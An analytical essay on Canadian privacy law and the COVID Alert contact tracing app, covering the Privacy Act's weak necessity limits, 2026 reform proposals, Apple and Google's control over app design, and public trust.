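Canadian governments sometimes suggested that privacy legislation had limited their response to the pandemic. In *Pandemic Privacy*, a report for the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, Ballard, Cutinha and Parsons (2021) found that this claim had no merit. Provincial health and emergency laws already let authorities collect, use and share personal information without consent in a health emergency. The researchers instead blamed poor policies and a weak capacity to handle data, which had also been problems in Canada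 during the 2003 SARS outbreak.

Their finding supports Austin and her co-authors' view that the law left room for a less restrictive app, but it doesn't show that Canadians would have accepted one. Ballard and colleagues warned that the emergency exceptions might go further than many people considered appropriate.

The Privacy Act, which covers federal institutions, was a weak limit in any case. Tanguay-Renaud and colleagues noted that it did not require the collection of personal information to be necessary or proportionate. Section 4 requires only that the information relate "directly to an operating program or activity of the institution". A federal contact tracing program could meet that standard while collecting more than it needed, since nearly any record of users' movements relates directly to tracing their contacts. The Charter would still apply, but someone would have to bring a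 constitutional case to enforce it.

Austin saw deeper problems in the law for private companies. She and Gillian Hadfield, then director of the Schwartz Reisman Institute, responded by letter to an Ontario government discussion paper on the subject. The institute's *Improving private sector privacy for Ontarians* summarizes their letter. They argued that consumers do not understand how companies use their data, so consent protects them poorly. But they were wary of Ontario's proposal to drop the consent requirement in some cases. Where a company did not rely on consent, they wanted the law to require it to use data reasonably and transparently.

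Austin and Hadfield also believed that the category of "personal information" no longer fitted how organizations process data. They thought the law should focus more on how data is analyzed and in what computing environment. They were not writing about COVID Alert, but its random codes illustrate the point, because the codes were a risk mainly if someone had receivers across a city to pick them up.

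Their doubts about consent pose a problem for the May 2020 brief, which relied on informed consent to make a voluntary app lawful. The brief concerned a government app with one stated purpose, which is easier to explain than a large company's data practices. But few users were likely to understand how an app like COVID Alert worked, and this strengthens the brief's case for safeguards that do not depend on consent.

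### Reform by December 2026

In the spring of 2026, the federal government began reviewing the Privacy Act, which it had not substantially updated since 1983. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *2026 Review of the Privacy Act* (2026) acknowledges that section 4 does not prevent institutions from collecting more than they need. A government directive requires that collection be necessary, but it lacks the force of law. The secretariat proposes a four-part legal test: an institution would need to have legal authority, collect only what it reasonably required for a clear purpose, expect the data to achieve that purpose, and have no less intrusive way of achieving it.

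These criteria resemble much of the Oakes test but leave out its final balancing step. An app could be the least intrusive way to find a handful of extra contacts and still not be worth a national register of names. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2026) supported the proposal in August but asked for an explicit proportionality requirement.

Other parts of the review could weaken the limits that Austin and her co-authors wanted. One proposal would let federal institutions reuse and share personal data without consent if this served the public interest or directly benefited individuals, under conditions such as necessity and strong safeguards. Other programs might then use a future contact tracing register, unless a separate statute prevented it. The commissioner's office wanted clear limits on such sharing. It also asked for the power to issue binding orders, because the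 government had proposed only letting the commissioner require an institution to write and publish a plan to correct its violations.

The Government of Canada (2026) accepted comments until 10 July and planned to publish a report in the winter of 2026–27, so the necessity test was still a proposal in December 2026.

On 15 June 2026, the Government of Canada (2026) introduced Bill C-36, the third attempt since 2020 to reform the private sector privacy law, by the law firm Gowling WLG's count. The bill was awaiting second reading debate in late July, according to the Parliament of Canada's *An Act to enact the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act* (2026). The same session was still under way in December, according to the House of Commons of Canada's *Order Paper and Notice Paper No. 180* (2026), so the bill had not lapsed with the end of a session. The bill concerns businesses, however,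 and would not add a necessity test to the Privacy Act for a federal app like COVID Alert.

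## Who should decide how such an app is built, and why did trust matter?

Canadian constitutional law left the federal government some room to build an app that shared more data with health officials, but Apple and Google left it much less. In the Toronto Star on 6 August 2020, Austin, Lie and Wong argued that the two companies had made a choice that elected governments should have made. The Schwartz Reisman Institute republished their article as *Design and privacy*.

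### The Toronto Star argument

Apple and Google did not allow apps on their system to use a centralized design or require personal information such as a phone number. A government could build a Bluetooth app without the system, but Austin and colleagues pointed out that those that tried had met technical difficulties or had given up and adopted it. The Canadian government therefore could not collect some data that would have been useful, even if it had wanted a different design and the Charter had allowed one. Austin and colleagues thought that "shareholder-driven multinational companies" should not decide which aspects of privacy to protect, because they do not answer to the public as elected governments do. These companies, which were themselves the biggest collectors of data, now controlled what governments could learn.

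The authors thought COVID Alert was useful enough to install. They wrote that its design should ease fears of the state abusing the data, and they took those fears seriously. Surveillance technology introduced in a crisis can shift power towards the state and harm freedom of speech, movement and association. They also objected to Apple and Google choosing the design, and that objection would apply even if the companies had chosen the best one available.

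At the Asper Centre panel in July, Austin had already called for more scrutiny of the companies. Chen's summary of the panel draws a contrast with Australia, where the centralized app had technical problems but the government could set rules for the data by law.

### Sharon's route to the same worry

Sharon (2020), in *Blind-sided by privacy?*, had reached a similar conclusion in July by drawing on a work of political philosophy, Michael Walzer's *Spheres of Justice* (1983). Walzer thought a just society could tolerate some inequality within each area of life, such as politics, medicine or education, as long as an advantage in one area did not bring advantages in the others. A politician may fairly win more votes than her rival, but her victory should not get her better medical care.

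Sharon applied this idea to Apple and Google. She argued that they used their legitimate advantage in making digital products to shape health care, where epidemiologists should have authority, and public policy, where elected governments should. In health care, she feared that software would displace contact tracers' expertise. Some public health experts wanted a centralized app so that they could check warnings before sending them and prevent false alarms. This reason was easier to overlook because many people had come to equate centralized apps with government surveillance. In politics, she cited a Latvian representative who described talks with the companies as running "into a Silicon Valley-built brick wall", though Latvia still adopted their system.

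Austin and colleagues saw weak privacy law as part of the problem, while Sharon worried that a company that protects privacy well may meet less resistance when it moves into a new area of life. She accepted some role for such companies, since a contact tracing app needs technical as well as epidemiological expertise, but she wanted law, professional practice and oversight to set conditions for their entry.

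Apple and Google adopted most features of their decentralized design from DP-3T, a protocol that a group of European academics had already published. Marcel Salathé, who helped write DP-3T, called supporting the companies' system a "no-brainer". The European Parliament also called for decentralized apps. Apple and Google had therefore taken one side in a public debate, but they could also impose that side's design on governments that disagreed.

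### What the conditions left open

Google (2020) set out its conditions in terms dated 4 May. An app on the system had to:

- serve only the response to COVID-19, and never law enforcement or the enforcement of quarantine
- work without access to the phone's location
- provide exposure warnings without requiring personal data
- keep uploaded keys for no more than 30 days
- be the country's only such app, unless the country had a regional approach or Google permitted another.

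Apple (2020) described similar limits on personal data and its use in a letter to US state attorneys general.

Google's terms let users volunteer personal data, which an app could share with others if the user consented and the response to COVID-19 required it. So COVID Alert could probably have shown Paul, the passenger on the bus, a button for sending his phone number to a contact tracer. The tracer could then have called Paul, asked about the ride and offered him help, but could not have learned from the app that Anna was the infected passenger, because the terms prohibited linking individual users. According to Chatham House, a British policy institute, Ireland's app used the same system and asked users to consent to some data collection, which helped with reporting on the app's effectiveness.

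Austin and colleagues were right that the companies had ruled out a national register of names. But they exaggerated in writing that Big Tech had made the "privacy first" decision for Canada, since the government could apparently have asked willing users for more information.

The conditions also limited what the data could be used for and how long it could be kept, much like the legal safeguards Austin and her co-authors had wanted in May. But Google wrote them and could grant some exceptions at its discretion. The conditions were a contract between Google and whoever offered the app, so Paul had no obvious way to enforce them if a health authority misused his data.

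### Could a government refuse?

In the companies' defence, their conditions protected people in countries with weak privacy laws, and no government had to use the system. Apple and Google sold phones around the world, and Chatham House reports that they feared setting a precedent for governments to track their populations. The American law professors Julie Cohen, Woodrow Hartzog and Laura Moy, writing for Brookings in *The dangers of tech-driven solutions to COVID-19*, cite Alipay Health Code, a Chinese health app that shared data with the police. Singapore's later disclosure about police access showed that a government could also go back on an assurance to users.

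Other designs remained possible. Apple told reporters that existing apps could continue without the system, according to VentureBeat's *Apple and Google prohibit location tracking in new contact tracing guidelines*. In its letter, Apple listed seven American contact tracing apps that it had allowed into its App Store outside the system, each backed by at least one state, territory or local government. The maker of a privacy app found that one of them, North Dakota's Care19, had been sending user information to Google and the location company Foursquare, contrary to its privacy policy. This supports the case for strict conditions, but Apple's ordinary review had not prevented the leak.

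Bluetooth apps built outside Apple and Google's contact tracing system were at a serious disadvantage. Apple's iOS and Google's Android accounted for 99.75% of the global market for mobile operating systems, and the companies' system improved Bluetooth detection between the two and saved battery power. *COVID-19 and Digital Contact Tracing*, an article in the *Cardozo Law Review*, explains that the companies reserved these benefits for official apps that adopted a decentralized design and accepted their terms.

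Britain's health service had started work on a centralized app in early March 2020, a month before Apple and Google announced their project. Soon after the app launched, reports appeared that it could not detect locked iPhones. Apple refused to let apps with a centralized design run Bluetooth in the background, and the health secretary, Matt Hancock, accused the company of being "intransigent". The government had spent about £11.8 million on the app by the time it announced it would switch to the Apple-Google system. The replacement came out on 24 September, and people had downloaded it 19 million times by the end of October.

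Chatham House blames the first app's failure on the companies' decision to withhold essential technology. The British government had also given people reasons to distrust it. It released the app without the data protection assessment that the law required, and leaked advice suggested that ministers might gain the ability to identify users. But Apple's rule applied to well-governed apps too. Australia made it a crime to misuse COVIDSafe data, and its app still had trouble on iPhones.

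A rule based on a government's laws would have been fairer to Australia, but Apple and Google would then have had to decide which governments deserved trust. That would have given them even more political power.

Germany's switch is less clear evidence of corporate pressure. Germany had also begun with a centralized design, and Chatham House counts it among the countries that switched after Apple would not change its position, but Sharon attributes its choice to the campaign for DP-3T. Apple's refusal and the campaign both favored a decentralized design, so the switch does not show which mattered more.

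France refused to adopt Apple and Google's decentralized model. Its officials asked the companies for a way to make a centralized app work, but they said they would support only decentralized technology. France launched its own app, StopCovid, on 2 June 2020, arguing that dependence on large technology companies would undermine the state's role in public health. The media portrayed the French government as caring less about privacy than Apple and Google did. Australia also kept its centralized app. Its deputy chief medical officer, Nick Coatsworth, objected that the Apple-Google model "takes out the middle person", meaning the contact tracer.

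Governments that joined the system still had to follow its conditions. The companies later blocked an update to the app in England and Wales that would have used people's records of venues they had visited to warn them about outbreaks there.

The conditions also protected people only from misuse of the apps. South Korea, Israel and Ghana obtained location data from mobile phone networks without asking the phones' owners. South Africa kept its power to demand location data from phone companies when it launched a decentralized app on the Apple-Google system in September 2020. A government could therefore track people without Apple and Google's help, but it could not easily build a working voluntary Bluetooth app for its contact tracers.

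### Trust and weak privacy law

A lawful app still fails if people do not install it. According to Chen, the July 2020 panel thought public trust in the app, the government and health authorities would be crucial to the app's effectiveness. In a joint statement quoted in MacRumors' *Apple and Google Launch COVID-19 Exposure Notification API* (2020), Apple and Google similarly defended their design by calling strong privacy protections "the best way to encourage use of these apps".

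Austin and colleagues thought the public's preference for such protections depended partly on the law, and they called Canada's privacy laws "antiquated and inadequate". People who doubt that the law will stop the state from misusing their data will prefer an app that gives the state none. The government then has a practical reason to choose that app, although health officials lose information they could have used. On this view, stronger privacy law could have let the government collect more data, because people would have had less reason to fear its misuse.

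In a related argument for Brookings, Cohen, Hartzog and Moy said that Apple and Google had treated privacy mainly as each person's control over their own data, when it can also exist within a relationship of trust. A patient may tell a contact tracer where she has been because she expects the tracer to keep it confidential. They wanted public health surveillance to be comprehensive instead of optional, with special laws requiring that the data be kept separate and secure, then destroyed after the emergency. Their proposal goes well beyond the voluntary app the Canadian authors had considered.

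The figures on use do not clearly support either the companies or Austin and colleagues. COVIDSafe, a centralized app backed by a strong law, had a larger share of users among patients in New South Wales than COVID Alert had among Canadians, although COVID Alert kept no central register. But the decentralized app in England and Wales was also used much more widely than COVID Alert, by roughly a quarter of the population. These figures come from different groups at different times, but they do not suggest that people would use only a decentralized app. They also do not show that the law persuaded Australians to use COVIDSafe. An Australian intelligence agency reportedly gained access to COVIDSafe data despite the law.

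People also needed a reason to use contact tracing apps, and those who declined mainly said they saw little benefit. An app that reassures people by collecting very little data leaves officials with less evidence that it works. COVID Alert's design may therefore have eased privacy concerns while strengthening doubts about the app's benefit.

### What the citizens' juries thought

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *The rule of trust* (2022) shows in more detail how people reasoned about trust. In July 2021, the institute and its partners brought together 50 members of the British public in two citizens' juries. Each jury met online for a week, heard from experts and discussed what good governance of pandemic data would require. The organizers chose jurors to reflect the country's diversity, but included extra people who were clinically vulnerable to COVID-19.

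The jurors concluded that trust in the use of data depends on good governance, and they judged the institutions as well as the technology. Some were more willing to trust the NHS, medical officers and local authorities than politicians, the civil service or private companies. One juror downloaded the contact tracing app but began to wonder "why am I doing it?" after politicians broke lockdown rules without consequences, a problem that a different app design could not have solved.

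Money also mattered. A juror who could work from home said they probably wouldn't have the app if they drove a taxi or worked in a shop, because a warning could cost them their income. Sick pay might do more than encryption or a privacy statute to persuade such workers to use the app.

Like Austin and colleagues, the jurors wanted legal checks on the government and clear limits on the use of data. They also proposed an independent body of experts, policy makers and members of the public to hold those responsible for such technology accountable. The jurors distrusted commercial companies, so Apple and Google's involvement may not have reassured everyone. However, the juries spent much of their time on vaccine passports and health records, and 50 people who had spent a week with experts cannot show how common their views were. The exercise also did not test whether a new law would lead more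 people to install an app.

### The three questions of 2023

In "COVID-19 and the Data Governance Gap", Austin placed contact tracing apps within a broader framework of three basic questions about any flow of data: who decides about it, on what basis, and with what accountability and oversight. According to her abstract, these questions can cover newly recognized harms from data and also draw attention to power, authority and legitimacy. She wrote that experience with the apps had shown how many governance problems remained unresolved.

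An inquiry limited to privacy would cover only whether COVID Alert revealed too much about Anna or Paul. Austin's questions also cover who ruled out having a contact tracer call Paul, and why. The answers below apply her questions to COVID Alert but are not her own.

Several parties decided how the app worked. Apple and Google excluded a central register and location data from their system. The federal government chose that system and did not ask users to volunteer a phone number. Provinces decided whether to join and how to hand out one-time keys, while users decided whether to install the app and report a positive test. The companies' decisions were the hardest to change, but the provinces' handling of keys probably did more to limit the number of warnings.

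They also had different reasons for their choices. Apple and Google wanted a design that would attract users and that no government could turn into a tracking system. Canada's government mainly wanted to warn people quickly, which the companies' system could do. But the government set no targets for the app in advance, so it had no agreed standard for judging whether the privacy it gained was worth the benefits it gave up.

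Google and Apple were the least accountable. The federal privacy commissioner reviewed COVID Alert, the government published an evaluation of it, and voters could punish the politicians who had chosen it. Google wrote in *Exposure Notification API launches to support public health agencies* that it and Apple had sought advice from health officials, scientists, privacy groups and government leaders around the world. But the companies could ignore that advice, and Canadians had no vote on the companies' conditions.

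Letting an elected government decide does not settle the other two questions. In March 2020, Israel's government ordered its domestic security agency to track infected people through their phones. Human rights groups challenged the order, and the Supreme Court required the government to get approval from parliament, which passed a law in July allowing the programme to continue.

Switzerland passed a law before launching its app, which used the Apple-Google system. The law of 19 June 2020 made the app voluntary and prohibited businesses from penalizing people who did not use it. It also required user data to stay on phones, excluded location data and made the source code public. Like Canada, Switzerland could not have obtained a centralized app from Apple and Google, but its legislators debated the design and took responsibility for it. Canada's Parliament could have passed a similar law for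 COVID Alert without breaking the companies' conditions.
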